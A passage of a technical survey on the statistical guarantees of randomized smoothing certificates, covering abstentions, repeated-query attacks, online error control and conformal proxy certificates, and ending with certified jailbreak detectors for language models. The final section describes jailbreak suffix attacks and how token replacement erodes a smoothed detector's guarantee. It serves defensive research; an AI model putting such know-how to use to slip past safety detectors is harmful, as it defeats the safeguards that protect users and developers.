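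The other way is to make honest inputs fail certification. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, trained networks that behave normally until a trigger pattern in the input prevents the certifier from proving robustness. Poisoning 1% of the training data cut certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. They attacked deterministic certifiers, but a smoothed classifier abstains in the same situation. Each abstention passes the query to a fallback, often a human operator, who may not be able to handle the load.

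### Answers and refusals

PREDICT, which needs less computation and returns a class without a radius, has the same gap, because its error limit of α is also calculated over all queries, including those it refuses. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues measured refusal rates of 12% with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. At those rates, a million queries give 880,000, 960,000 and 990,000 answers, respectively. With α = 0.001, an average of at most 1,000 of these answers are sampling errors, which is only 0.11% of the answers even with 100 copies.

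The smoothed classifier's own mistakes are far more common. With 100 copies, PREDICT labelled 65% of the images correctly and about 23% incorrectly. More noise increases both abstention and misclassification. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) separates the two effects and suggests that abstention may account for more of the lost accuracy than misclassification.

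Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force PREDICT to abstain. Such an attack can also make the remaining answers unreliable. If two classes are almost exactly tied on an input, PREDICT with 100 copies needs 67 votes for one of them, so it abstains more than 99.9% of the time. When it does answer, it is wrong about half the time. The guarantee still holds because wrong answers make up less than 0.1% of all attempts.

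A service therefore has to publish its abstentions along with its certificates. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that a query that fails certification in its experiments has no radius to report, and that leaving it out would overstate the guarantee. For its attack tests, the paper instead makes the classifier always return a label. Otherwise an attack could fail only because the model abstained, which would make the defence look better than it is.

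### Submitting the same input again

The two services above received a million different inputs. An attacker can instead submit one input repeatedly until it passes. If the input lies just under the threshold, each run of CERTIFY issues a false certificate with probability up to 0.001. At that rate, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average, which take about 31 hours of the service's computing time at 110 seconds each. Attacking PREDICT takes much less time. On the tied input, it gives the wrong class about once in 2,300 attempts, which take less than six minutes at 0.15 seconds each.

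Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. To measure its effect on smoothing, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the results into groups, and took a majority vote in each. Accuracy kept falling as they allowed the attacker more attempts, even with 100 copies per vote. They didn't allow abstentions. PREDICT would have abstained on many of the votes that came out wrong, which slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

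Their remedy is to fix the random seed, so the classifier uses the same noise for every query and always gives the same answer to the same input. Against a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, the fixed version was as robust as the random one once each vote used about five copies. But that experiment tested only one attack, and a certificate has to hold against all of them. Fixed noise is also vulnerable to the search for misleading images described earlier.

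#### What caching can do

A cache avoids this weakness. The service draws fresh noise the first time it receives an input, stores the result, and returns it whenever anyone submits the same input again. It can do the same without storage by computing the seed from the input and a secret key. Either way, each distinct input has only one chance to produce a false certificate.

The cache has to store abstentions as well as certificates. If it stores only certificates, the attacker can resubmit an input until the service issues a false certificate, which it will then return every time. Even if the cache stores both, every later user who submits an input with a false certificate will receive the same one. The operator also has to clear the cache whenever the model changes.

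Storing the votes is more flexible than storing the verdict. With a confidence sequence, the service can resume sampling where it stopped when an input is resubmitted, and the total chance of error for that input stays at α however many times it is submitted. An honest user whose image was undecided at the cap can get a decision later.

None of this stops an attacker who changes the input slightly. Changing any one of an ImageNet picture's 150,528 values by a single level out of 255 creates a new input at a distance of 0.004 from the original. The radius given by the formula can't change by more than that distance. It usually changes by only about 0.00001, far below the sampling error, because the squares of its sensitivities to the individual values sum to at most 1. The attacker therefore has at least 150,000 nearly identical inputs to try, each with fresh noise.

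The service could match near-duplicates instead. This is safe for true certificates. If the stored certificate for x has radius R, an input at distance d < R from x gets the same class with radius R − d and no new sampling. Abstentions are harder to reuse, because if the service refuses everything close to a refused input, an attacker can block honest users by submitting borderline inputs near theirs. Limiting queries per customer is cruder, but it also works against slightly altered inputs, at least until the attacker opens more accounts.

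### Dividing a budget with no end

Suppose an operator wants at most a 0.1% chance of any false certificate over the whole life of the service. Dividing α equally requires a known number of queries, and a public service has no last query. The operator can instead give each query a smaller level than the one before, chosen so that the levels sum to α. One such schedule gives query i the level

αᵢ = 6α / (π²i²),

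where π is now the usual constant. The sum works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. By the union bound, the chance of even one false certificate in an infinite stream is then at most α.

At α = 0.001, the millionth query gets a level of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 100,000 unanimous samples, the largest radius it can certify is 3.39σ, compared with 3.79σ for the first query and 3.30σ for the billionth. An attacker who floods the service to use up the levels therefore achieves very little.

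However, the schedule has to shrink slowly. Javanmard and Montanari (2016) give halving the level each time as a simple example in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*. With 100,000 samples per query, a service that halved the level each time could not certify anything after query 99,990, because even a unanimous vote would no longer rule out a probability of one half.

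*Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (Xu and Ramdas, 2020) uses the term alpha-death for the point at which the levels have become so small that a procedure rejects almost nothing. This is a serious problem in drug trials, because each trial has a limited number of patients. A smoothing service, however, can draw more noise samples, and it needs 4.7 times as many to keep the first query's ceiling of 3.79σ at the millionth query.

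### Controlling the false share as queries arrive

An operator who can tolerate some false certificates may prefer to limit the share of issued certificates that are false. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005) analysed this problem of selective reporting for batches of confidence intervals. Weinstein and Ramdas (2019), in *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate*, extend their work to endless streams and begin with a company that tests a new drug every week. The company reports a 99% confidence interval only if the measured effect is more than three standard errors above zero. If all the drugs are useless, it would report an interval about once every 14 years, and every reported interval would be wrong, even though the method that produces them is right 99% of the time.

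The false coverage rate extends the false discovery rate to intervals. It is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value, with the share counted as zero if none are reported. Both rates apply to a preset-radius certificate, since it rejects the hypothesis that the class probability is too low and reports an interval entirely above the threshold.

The most direct solution would be to make each certificate reliable given that the service issued it. Weinstein and Ramdas explain how to build such conditional intervals, but these can't always support the claim that led to their selection. If an input isn't robust at the preset radius, any certificate for that radius is false, so no procedure that sometimes issues one can make it reliable for that input. The service can keep the rate of false certificates low only on average over the stream.

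#### Earning a larger budget

Online methods let the budget grow with the number of certificates issued. Foster and Stine introduced the idea in 2008 under the name alpha-investing: a procedure starts with a small budget, pays for each test, and earns more with every discovery. Weinstein and Ramdas's LORD-CI sets the levels so that, after every query t,

α₁ + α₂ + … + αₜ ≤ q × (certificates issued so far, or 1 if there are none),

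where q is the target share. The left side includes the levels of queries that ended in abstention. Since it bounds the expected number of false certificates, that number is at most q times the expected number issued.

Suppose the service with 1,000 robust inputs sets q at 1%. It issues about 900 true certificates in a million queries, so its levels can sum to about 9 and average 9 × 10⁻⁶. The table compares the largest possible radii, in units of σ, at the levels discussed so far:

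| Rule | Level | 100,000 samples | 1,000 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same level for every query | 10⁻³ | 3.81 | 2.46 | 1.50 |
| False share of 1%, average level | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.68 | 2.27 | 1.23 |
| No false certificate in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 3.53 | 2.04 | 0.89 |
| No false certificate ever, millionth query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.39 | 1.82 | 0.54 |

The last two rules hold with 99.9% probability. Guaranteeing that no certificate is ever false, instead of allowing a 1% false share, lowers the ceiling by only 8% with 100,000 samples but by more than half with 100. Online control of the false share is therefore most useful to a service that can take only a few samples per query.

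It also gives an attacker a new way to obtain a false certificate. Javanmard and Montanari note that the burden of proof falls as discoveries accumulate. In one version of their LORD method, each discovery adds to the levels of later tests, and after a long unbroken run of discoveries the level approaches q. An attacker can submit thousands of easy images, such as slightly different blank pictures, and collect a true certificate for each. The next borderline input is then tested at a level near 1%, where about one attempt in 100 can succeed, instead of one in 111,000 at the average level. The false share over the whole stream stays below 1%, but the blank pictures supply most of the true certificates. Separate budgets for each customer or a cap on the level would contain this attack.

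#### What the methods assume

The LORD-CI bound limits the expected number of false certificates divided by the expected number issued. This ratio can differ greatly from the expected share of certificates that are false. If a service issues 1,000 true certificates on one day in ten and a single false one on each of the other days, the ratio is 0.9% but the expected daily share is 90%. Javanmard and Montanari proved that LORD controls the expected share if the tests are independent and the rule is monotone, meaning that an extra discovery never lowers a later level. Weinstein and Ramdas need a similar condition, that an extra certificate never makes the service less likely to issue later ones.

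Adaptive users break these conditions. If an attacker sends a harder input after each success, an extra certificate makes the next one less likely. The bound on the ratio still holds because, with fresh noise, each run fails with probability at most its level, whatever happened before.

*SCORE* (2026) tested 12 online methods on streams in which each observation was correlated with the one before. All 12 kept the false discovery rate below the target when their statistics were valid given the past. When the p-values were valid only individually, control of that rate failed completely. A service that reuses noise across queries risks the same failure.

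E-values, such as the gambler's wealth in a betting test, allow weaker assumptions. For a fixed batch, Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, showed that a simple procedure controls the false discovery rate for any kind of dependence. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, obtained the same result for streams with a method called e-LOND. It gives test t the level

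αₜ = q × γₜ × (discoveries so far + 1),

where the weights γₜ are fixed in advance and sum to at most 1, and it makes a discovery if the e-value Eₜ is at least 1/αₜ.

The proof bounds how much each false discovery adds to the false share. A false discovery at test t adds 1 divided by the final number of discoveries. The 1 is at most αₜEₜ, because a discovery requires αₜEₜ to be at least 1. The final number of discoveries is at least the number before test t plus 1, a factor that also appears in αₜ and cancels, so the false discovery adds at most qγₜEₜ. An e-value averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so these contributions sum to at most q on average. The proof doesn't assume independence. To allow any dependence among ordinary p-values, r-LOND has to divide its levels by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about 14 at the millionth test.

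Xu and Ramdas extend e-LOND to confidence intervals and allow any rule for choosing which to report. The intervals must come from e-values. Voráček's betting intervals do, so a service that samples until the answer is clear can use the method directly. The level for each query depends heavily on the weights γₜ. With γₜ proportional to 1/t² and a 1% target, the millionth query gets a level of about 5 × 10⁻¹² after 900 certificates, which is stricter than dividing a 0.1% error probability equally among a million queries. Weights proportional to 1/(t ln² t) raise the level to about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

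"Any dependence" covers noise reused on a fixed list of inputs, but not a user who searches for inputs on which that noise gives misleading results. The wealth for an input chosen that way can average more than 1.

Later methods recover some of the lost power. *e-GAI* (2025) combines e-values with alpha-investing for tests that are valid given the past. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) gives a method that makes at least as many discoveries as e-LOND on every stream, and more on some. One version of the method takes up to about t² steps for decision t, or about a trillion at the millionth query. The other takes a number of steps proportional to ln t.

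Both versions limit the expected value of the highest false share the stream ever reaches. An ordinary false discovery rate guarantee applies only at times fixed in advance, so it doesn't protect an operator if a critic chooses to publish the figures at the worst moment.

### A limit on the running count

The expected share is an average, but an operator may want a limit on the actual number of false certificates so far. The earlier limit of about 1,120 in a million holds with 99.9% probability at the millionth query. That probability doesn't cover all earlier and later queries at once, so an operator who checks the count continually can't rely on it.

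A limit that holds at all times follows from the same reasoning as the betting tests. Let Vₜ be the number of false certificates after t queries. With fresh noise, each new query adds one with probability at most α, whatever has happened before. Fix a positive number λ. Each query multiplies e^(λVₜ) by e^λ if the new certificate is false and by 1 otherwise, so the average multiplier is at most 1 + α(e^λ − 1). Dividing by this amount once per query gives

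Mₜ = e^(λVₜ) / (1 + α(e^λ − 1))ᵗ.

M starts at 1, and its expected next value never exceeds its current value. Such a process is a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 1/ρ is at most ρ. Solving for Vₜ shows that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, every t satisfies

Vₜ < ( ln(1/ρ) + t ln(1 + α(e^λ − 1)) ) / λ.

The right side grows linearly with t. When α and ρ are both 0.001 and λ = 0.117, it is about 59 + 0.00106t.

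*Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, 2018) derives many classical inequalities, including Bernstein's, from line-crossing arguments of this type. *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (Katsevich and Ramdas, 2018) gives limits on false discoveries of the form c × (a + the estimated number), usually with a = 1. For ρ = 0.001, c is 3.34. The formula above gives the same value, apart from a slight rounding up, when e^λ − 1 equals ln(1/ρ).

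The table compares both lines with the Bernstein limit for a single time chosen in advance:

| Queries | 59 + 0.00106t | 3.34 × (1 + 0.001t) | One time chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 37 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 165 | 337 | 140 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,120 | 3,344 | 1,120 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,667 | 33,408 | 10,374 |

Choosing λ = 0.117 makes the line tightest near a million queries, where it is almost as tight as the Bernstein limit, but very loose early in the stream. An operator can give both lines a failure probability of 0.0005 each and use whichever is lower at each moment. This raises their starting values from 59 to 65 and from 3.3 to 3.7. The operator has to choose λ before the stream begins.

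At any time, the operator can divide the limit on false certificates by the number of certificates issued to get a limit on the false share. After a million queries at α = 0.001, the false share is at most 1.2% for the service with 100,000 robust inputs and at most 59% for the one with 1,000. If the second service runs every query at α = 10⁻⁵ instead, the limit after t queries is about 8 + 0.000016t. After a million queries, that is at most 24 false certificates, or less than 3% of those issued. With 100,000 samples, the stricter level lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

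The argument also works when the level changes from query to query, as long as each level depends only on the past. The sum of the levels then replaces αt in Katsevich and Ramdas's form of the limit. Xu and Ramdas's SupLORD method uses this limit to choose the levels, so that the limit on the false share stays below a preset value once the procedure has made a certain number of discoveries. In one of their experiments, the false share had to stay below 15% with 95% probability from the 30th discovery on. Delaying the guarantee lets the method make more discoveries than an earlier one that controls the share from the start.

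Suppose the service with few robust inputs must keep its false share to at most 1% when it issues its 1,000th certificate, with 99.9% probability. The limit 3.34 × (1 + the sum of the levels) then has to be at most 10, so the levels can sum to 1.99. At 900 certificates per million queries, the levels can average about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, one-fifth of the average level for a 1% share in expectation. With 100,000 samples per query, the stricter level lowers the largest possible radius by about 1%.

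## Cheap certificates that hold on average over inputs

The guarantees so far hold for each input separately, and each query needs enough noisy runs of the base classifier to certify it individually. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes certifying an input with one noisy run, but the error bound then holds only on average over inputs, which makes it a marginal guarantee. At the paper's usual setting of α = 0.05, an average of at most 5% of queries are false approvals, where the service approves an answer that an attack has changed. For some individual inputs, the probability of a false approval can be close to 1.

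### Choosing a threshold from examples

The method builds on conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in a paper of that name. In one of their examples, a network scores each pixel of a gut image by how likely it is to be part of a polyp, and a program marks the pixels that score above a threshold. The loss is the share of polyp pixels that the program misses. Lowering the threshold marks more pixels and never increases the loss.

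To keep the average loss on a new image at or below α, the program needs n calibration images on which it can compute the loss. For each possible threshold, it adds up the n losses, adds 1 (the largest loss the new image could have), and divides by n + 1. It then uses the least cautious threshold at which the result is at most α.

This works if the calibration images and the new one are exchangeable. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent. Images from a camera whose lens is slowly getting dirty are not exchangeable.

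To prove this, suppose we also knew the new image's loss and picked the least cautious threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. That choice doesn't depend on the order of the images. By exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α. The real program uses 1 in place of the unknown loss, so its threshold is at least as cautious and its expected loss can't be higher.

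Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target loss of 10% and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

### Tuning the proxy

Zargarbashi and colleagues apply this to a proxy certificate, a cheap test that stands in for the full smoothing certificate at a preset radius r. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the base classifier, and approves if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold. The operator tunes the threshold as follows:

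1. Collect inputs from the expected traffic (200 to 500 in most of the experiments). They need no labels, because the certificate doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct.
2. Run the full certificate on each, using 50 noisy copies to find the class and 1,950 to certify it.
3. Add fresh noise to each input once and record the classifier's score for that class.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the inputs that the full certificate rejected.

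Only the rejected inputs can count as errors, since no perturbation within r changes the answer on the others.

An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacker alters the query but not the calibration inputs. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces this problem to work from 2022 showing that ordinary conformal methods lose their guarantee under small perturbations. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest calibrating on the worst loss within the radius, but computing this worst loss is itself a certification problem.

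The solution is to apply the smoothing argument to the proxy. If the proxy approves a clean input with probability β over the noise, it approves any input within r of it with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ). This bound is a concave function of β, so its average over all inputs is at most its value at the average β. The operator can therefore guarantee α under attack by tuning the proxy on clean inputs to the stricter level

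α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

For α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%. With 500 calibration inputs, the proxy may approve at most 12 of them that the full certificate rejected, since (12 + 1)/501 is 2.6%. Only the clean input behind a query has to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, and the service never needs access to that clean input.

The stricter level falls quickly as the radius grows, from 0.41% at radius 0.5 to 0.083% at 0.75. At 0.75, with fewer than about 1,200 calibration inputs, the added 1 alone exceeds the budget, so the proxy can't approve anything.

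The same researchers had already used a single noisy copy of each input for conformal prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the right one with a chosen probability. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) processed 5,000 ImageNet images with a large model in under three minutes. The method from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) took almost six hours because it needed 128 copies per image to produce comparable sets. The single-copy sets varied more from one noise draw to the next, and the guarantee holds under attack only if every query gets fresh noise.

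### Results and costs on ImageNet

At radius 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of ImageNet images, while the full certificate covered 70.1%. The measured error, the share of images that the proxy approved but the full certificate did not cover, was 2.29%. Some of those images may be robust, since a smoothing certificate can fail to cover a robust input. The proxy also rejected about 16% of all images even though the full certificate covered them.

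The certification step takes one run of the classifier instead of 1,950. The service still has to choose the class by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input, so the total per query falls from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of 39. For a million queries, that is 51 million runs instead of 2 billion.

An operator can also use the proxy as a first stage and run the full certificate on whatever it rejects. This fallback mode certified 72.35% of images, made up of the 70.06% that the full certificate certifies and the 2.29% that the proxy wrongly approves. Those errors remain because the second stage never rechecks an approval. Zargarbashi and colleagues report an average of 779 runs for certification and 829 end to end, a reduction of about 2.4 times. Those averages are based on the proxy rejecting 39.9% of images. Its approval rate of 56.1% implies that it rejects 43.9%, which would raise the averages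 to about 857 and 907 runs.

| Radius | Full certificate covers | Proxy approves | Level for clean inputs | Measured error | End-to-end runs with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 5.0% | 4.17% | 523 |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.7% | 2.29% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.6% | 1.25% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.41% | 0.26% | 1,512 |

The errors were measured on clean images, so it is fair to compare them with the stricter level rather than with 5%. The proxy's error is roughly 80% of that level at the three smaller radii and 63% at the largest.

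The proxy needs fewer runs partly because it is compared with a certificate that always draws 1,950 copies. At radius 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a class needs a probability of only 0.61, which Voráček's betting test can confirm after 19 unanimous votes at a failure level of 0.001. Including the 50 copies used to choose the class, an easy image takes 69 runs, against 51 for the proxy, and the resulting certificate holds for that particular image. Less clear-cut images need more runs, so the proxy still uses fewer on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave early stopping and class prediction with less computation to future work.

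A variant of the proxy takes the class and the approval from the same noisy run, so each query needs only one run. Its guarantee covers a different event, in which the proxy approves but the noisy run gives a different class from the one the base classifier gives the clean input. Another variant uses more runs for calibration, drawing 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input and bounding the effect of an attack on each input separately. This is less pessimistic than bounding the average. With a larger ImageNet model, it raised the approval rate from the ordinary proxy's 37.5% to 49.8% at radius 0.5, and from 0% to 38.9% at radius 0.75. The full certificate for this model uses 10,000 copies per input, so calibrating on 400 inputs took about as many runs as fully certifying 1,200.

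As with CERTIFY, the share of errors among approvals can be much higher than the share among all queries. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, errors made up 4.1% of approvals. In a test on news articles where an attacker could insert up to five tokens (words or word fragments), the proxy approved 4.5% of inputs, and its measured error was 3.3% of all inputs, so nearly three-quarters of its approvals lacked a full certificate. The full certificate also covers deletions and substitutions, so many of those articles may well withstand insertions alone. When the attacker could insert nothing, only 1.5% of articles lacked a certificate, so the proxy approved every article and still met the 5% target.

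### One threshold for a million queries

At α = 0.05, the expected number of false approvals in a million queries can reach 50,000, fifty times the limit for CERTIFY at its standard failure level. That expectation averages over calibration sets as well as queries, but a service usually has only one calibration set.

CERTIFY's sampling errors are independent when each query uses fresh noise, so the number of errors stays close to its mean. The proxy, however, applies the same threshold to every query. If the calibration set happens to contain too few of the inputs on which the proxy is wrong, the threshold is too low for all million queries. Marques points out that errors from a shared threshold are dependent even if the inputs are independent.

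Marques also derives the exact distribution of a calibrated threshold's long-run error rate, a beta distribution that depends only on the target error rate α and the number of calibration examples n. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which shrinks with more calibration examples but not with more queries. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes the error rate of a single deployment as one draw from this distribution. In its example, a method with a 10% error target and 30 calibration examples has about a 15% chance of an error rate above 15%, and a 4% chance of one above 20%.

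The same beta distribution applies to the proxy, since each approval depends only on whether a score exceeds the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, where the level for clean inputs is 2.97%. Over 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each, the error averaged 2.80% with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points. The beta distribution predicts a mean of 2.79% and a standard deviation of 0.74 points, and the small size of the test set explains most of the difference in spread.

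For a million queries, this means about 28,000 approvals without a full certificate, with a standard deviation of 7,600. If the errors were independent at a known rate of 2.8%, the standard deviation would be 165. Under the beta distribution, about 37% of calibration sets of this size give a clean error rate above 2.97%, which puts the bound under attack above 5%. One set in 20 gives a clean error rate above 4.1%. At 4.1%, the bound under attack is 6.7%, or 67,000 false approvals in a million queries.

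#### A guarantee for the calibration set in use

An operator who calibrates once may want a bound that holds with high probability for that calibration set. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes risk-controlling prediction sets, which keep the average risk below a limit with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) calls such a bound a calibration-conditional certificate. The proxy's published guarantee holds only in expectation, but the stronger version is easy to build with the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses that bound in a similar way.

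With 500 calibration inputs at radius 0.12, ordinary conformal risk control allows the proxy to accept 13 inputs that the full certificate rejected. This number falls to 8 if the error rate on clean inputs must stay below 2.97% with 95% probability, and to 4 if the required probability is 99.9%. The next table gives the calculated average error rate on clean inputs for each case.

| Calibration inputs | Conformal risk control | Standard deviation | With 99.9% probability |
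|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.97% | 1.68 points | impossible |
| 500 | 2.79% | 0.74 points | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 2.96% | 0.24 points | 2.3% |
| 50,000 | 2.97% | 0.08 points | 2.7% |

A lower error rate means a higher threshold and fewer approvals, so the stronger guarantee leaves most of the error budget unused when the calibration set is small. A large service can calibrate on more inputs. Running the full certificate on 5,000 inputs takes 10 million runs, which adds 10 runs per query over a million queries.

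Given a good threshold, the remaining errors are independent if the clean inputs are independent draws and the noise is fresh. Bernstein's inequality then limits the false approvals in a million attacked queries to about 50,800 with 99.9% probability. Calibration can also fail, so the total chance of exceeding that number is at most 0.2%.

#### When the traffic changes

A large calibration set doesn't help if later queries come from a different population. For example, a new group of customers can raise the error rate for as long as the old threshold stays in use.

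Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the damage from a change in inputs by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their bound for arbitrary data adds this distance once for every calibration example. With 500 examples, a distance of only 0.001 adds 50 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. If the calibration inputs are independent draws from one population and the queries come from another, a simpler argument gives a bound that adds the distance only once. A distance of 0.001 then allows at most 1,000 more false approvals per million queries. If live monitoring detects the change, the operator can recalibrate on recent unlabelled inputs.

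### Clean traffic and chosen targets

Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that most inputs in real systems are clean, so running the model thousands of times on each one is largely wasted. They suggest using the proxy for tasks that tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, or deciding which queries need the full certificate. Wrongly approving a clean query does no immediate harm, because no attacker has changed its answer. If attackers picked their targets at random, on average at most 5% of attacks would both change the answer and be approved.

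Real attackers can choose their targets. The paper's threat model assumes they have the model's weights and the clean input, so they can run the proxy and the full certificate to look for inputs that the proxy nearly always approves but whose answer they can change. Suppose 10,000 of a million queries are successful attacks on such inputs. The false-approval rate is still only 1%, well within the guarantee. At a failure level of 0.001, CERTIFY would issue at most about 10 false certificates on the same 10,000 queries. The argument that attacks are rare therefore justifies the method that needs less compute only if attackers can't select their targets, or if a few thousand successful attacks are acceptable.

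The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who also supplies the clean inputs, because those inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. The paper excludes this case by assuming that the attacker doesn't control the distribution of clean inputs, but a public service can't assume that about its customers.

Under a standard attack on smoothed classifiers, the proxy's error on CIFAR-10 was 0.69% at radius 0.12 and 0.26% at radius 0.25. These are averages over all the test images, so they don't show how well an attacker could do by picking the most vulnerable ones. On clean images at radius 0.12, the errors were concentrated just above the threshold. Images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88 had an error rate of 10% to 11%, while the tenth of images with the highest scores had a rate of 0.1%.

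#### Errors in small groups

Even without an attacker, the errors can fall mostly on one kind of input. If a group makes up 2% of the traffic, every one of its queries could be falsely approved and still use less than half of a 5% error budget. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* warns that a global threshold can keep the majority within the limit while a minority group exceeds it, and nothing in the procedure would reveal this.

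The CIFAR-10 results by class show moderate differences at radius 0.12:

| Class | Approved | Error, share of all inputs | Error, share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.51% | 3.8% |
| Truck | 62.1% | 3.46% | 5.6% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.75% | 12.0% |
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.16% | 12.4% |
| All ten classes | 47.0% | 2.80% | 5.95% |

Trucks have the highest error as a share of all inputs, but an approval is least reliable for cats and deer. A user who sees only the approvals would care about the last column, which the guarantee doesn't limit even on average. On ImageNet at the same radius, the error was zero for the best 100 classes and 4.28% for the worst 100, and a figure for 100 classes can hide much higher errors in individual classes.

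Calibrating a separate threshold for each group would control each group's rate. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies such guarantees, which still hold only on average over calibration sets. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of predictions for Alzheimer's patients, found that a shared threshold failed subgroups with more extreme prediction errors than the whole population, and that separate thresholds did badly for subgroups with few calibration patients.

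For the proxy at radius 0.14, each group needs at least 36 calibration inputs before any input in it can be approved, and at radius 0.5 it needs 244. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at the larger radius would take 244,000 full certifications. The operator should define the groups by something an attacker can't alter, such as the customer account or the camera. If the threshold depended on the predicted class, an attacker who changed the class would also change the threshold.

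## Certificates for language models

Guarantees for language models often use the same Clopper–Pearson bound as CERTIFY, but their probabilities describe different events. In a guarantee about a single prompt, the randomness comes only from the noise that a defence adds or from the model's sampling of words. In a guarantee about a population of prompts, it also comes from the tester's random draw of prompts. Forecasts of rare failures also start from a random draw of prompts, but they extrapolate beyond it without stating a probability of error.

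Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, prompts that make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. One common kind adds a suffix to a harmful request, usually a string of characters found by a search program.

### Smoothing over words

Gaussian noise has no obvious meaning for text, since a number can't be added to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points this out and adds that noise must not change the chat template, the fixed text around a user's message. Its method removes random parts of the prompt and leaves the template unchanged.

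Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derived certificates that make no assumption about how attacks work. They smooth a safety detector, a model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. In one version, the noise hides each token with probability β. Suppose the detector flags a share p of the noisy copies of a harmful prompt, and an attacker then replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the noise hides all d of them, and the altered prompt looks just like the original. In the worst case, the attacker spoils every other copy, so the share still flagged is at least

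p − (1 − β^d).

This bound falls quickly as more tokens are replaced. With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, a detector that flagged 99.9% of the copies before the replacement is only guaranteed to flag 0.9% afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore count a prompt as harmful if the detector flags at least 0.000046 of its copies, or about one in 22,000. Even then, masking at β = 0.1 can't certify five replaced tokens, because β⁵ is below that threshold. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or higher, the average radius in the configurations they checked dropped to zero.

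The researchers tested 50 harmful requests, with a million noisy copies of each. A detector built on GPT-4o was certified against an average of 2.00 replaced tokens when the noise masked tokens and 2.02 when it substituted random ones. The researchers also estimated by hand how many tokens one can replace before a request stops being harmful. On average, requests stayed harmful through 2.12 replacements, so a detector with a much larger certified radius would also flag harmless text. The suffix attacks in their other tests added 20 tokens.

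The confidence level was 99% for each prompt, with no correction for the number of prompts. The expected number of false certificates is therefore at most 0.5 among the 50 prompts, and would be at most 10,000 among a million. Lowering the allowed error probability per prompt from 1% to 10⁻⁹ would weaken the certificates little here, because a million unanimous copies would still support the largest possible masking radius, four tokens.

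Running such a detector is harder than certifying it. If an attacker has reduced the share of copies that get flagged to one in 22,000, the service must check about 150,000 copies to have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one flagged copy. If it checked ten copies, it would find a flagged one in about one of every 2,200 attempts.

### SmoothLLM

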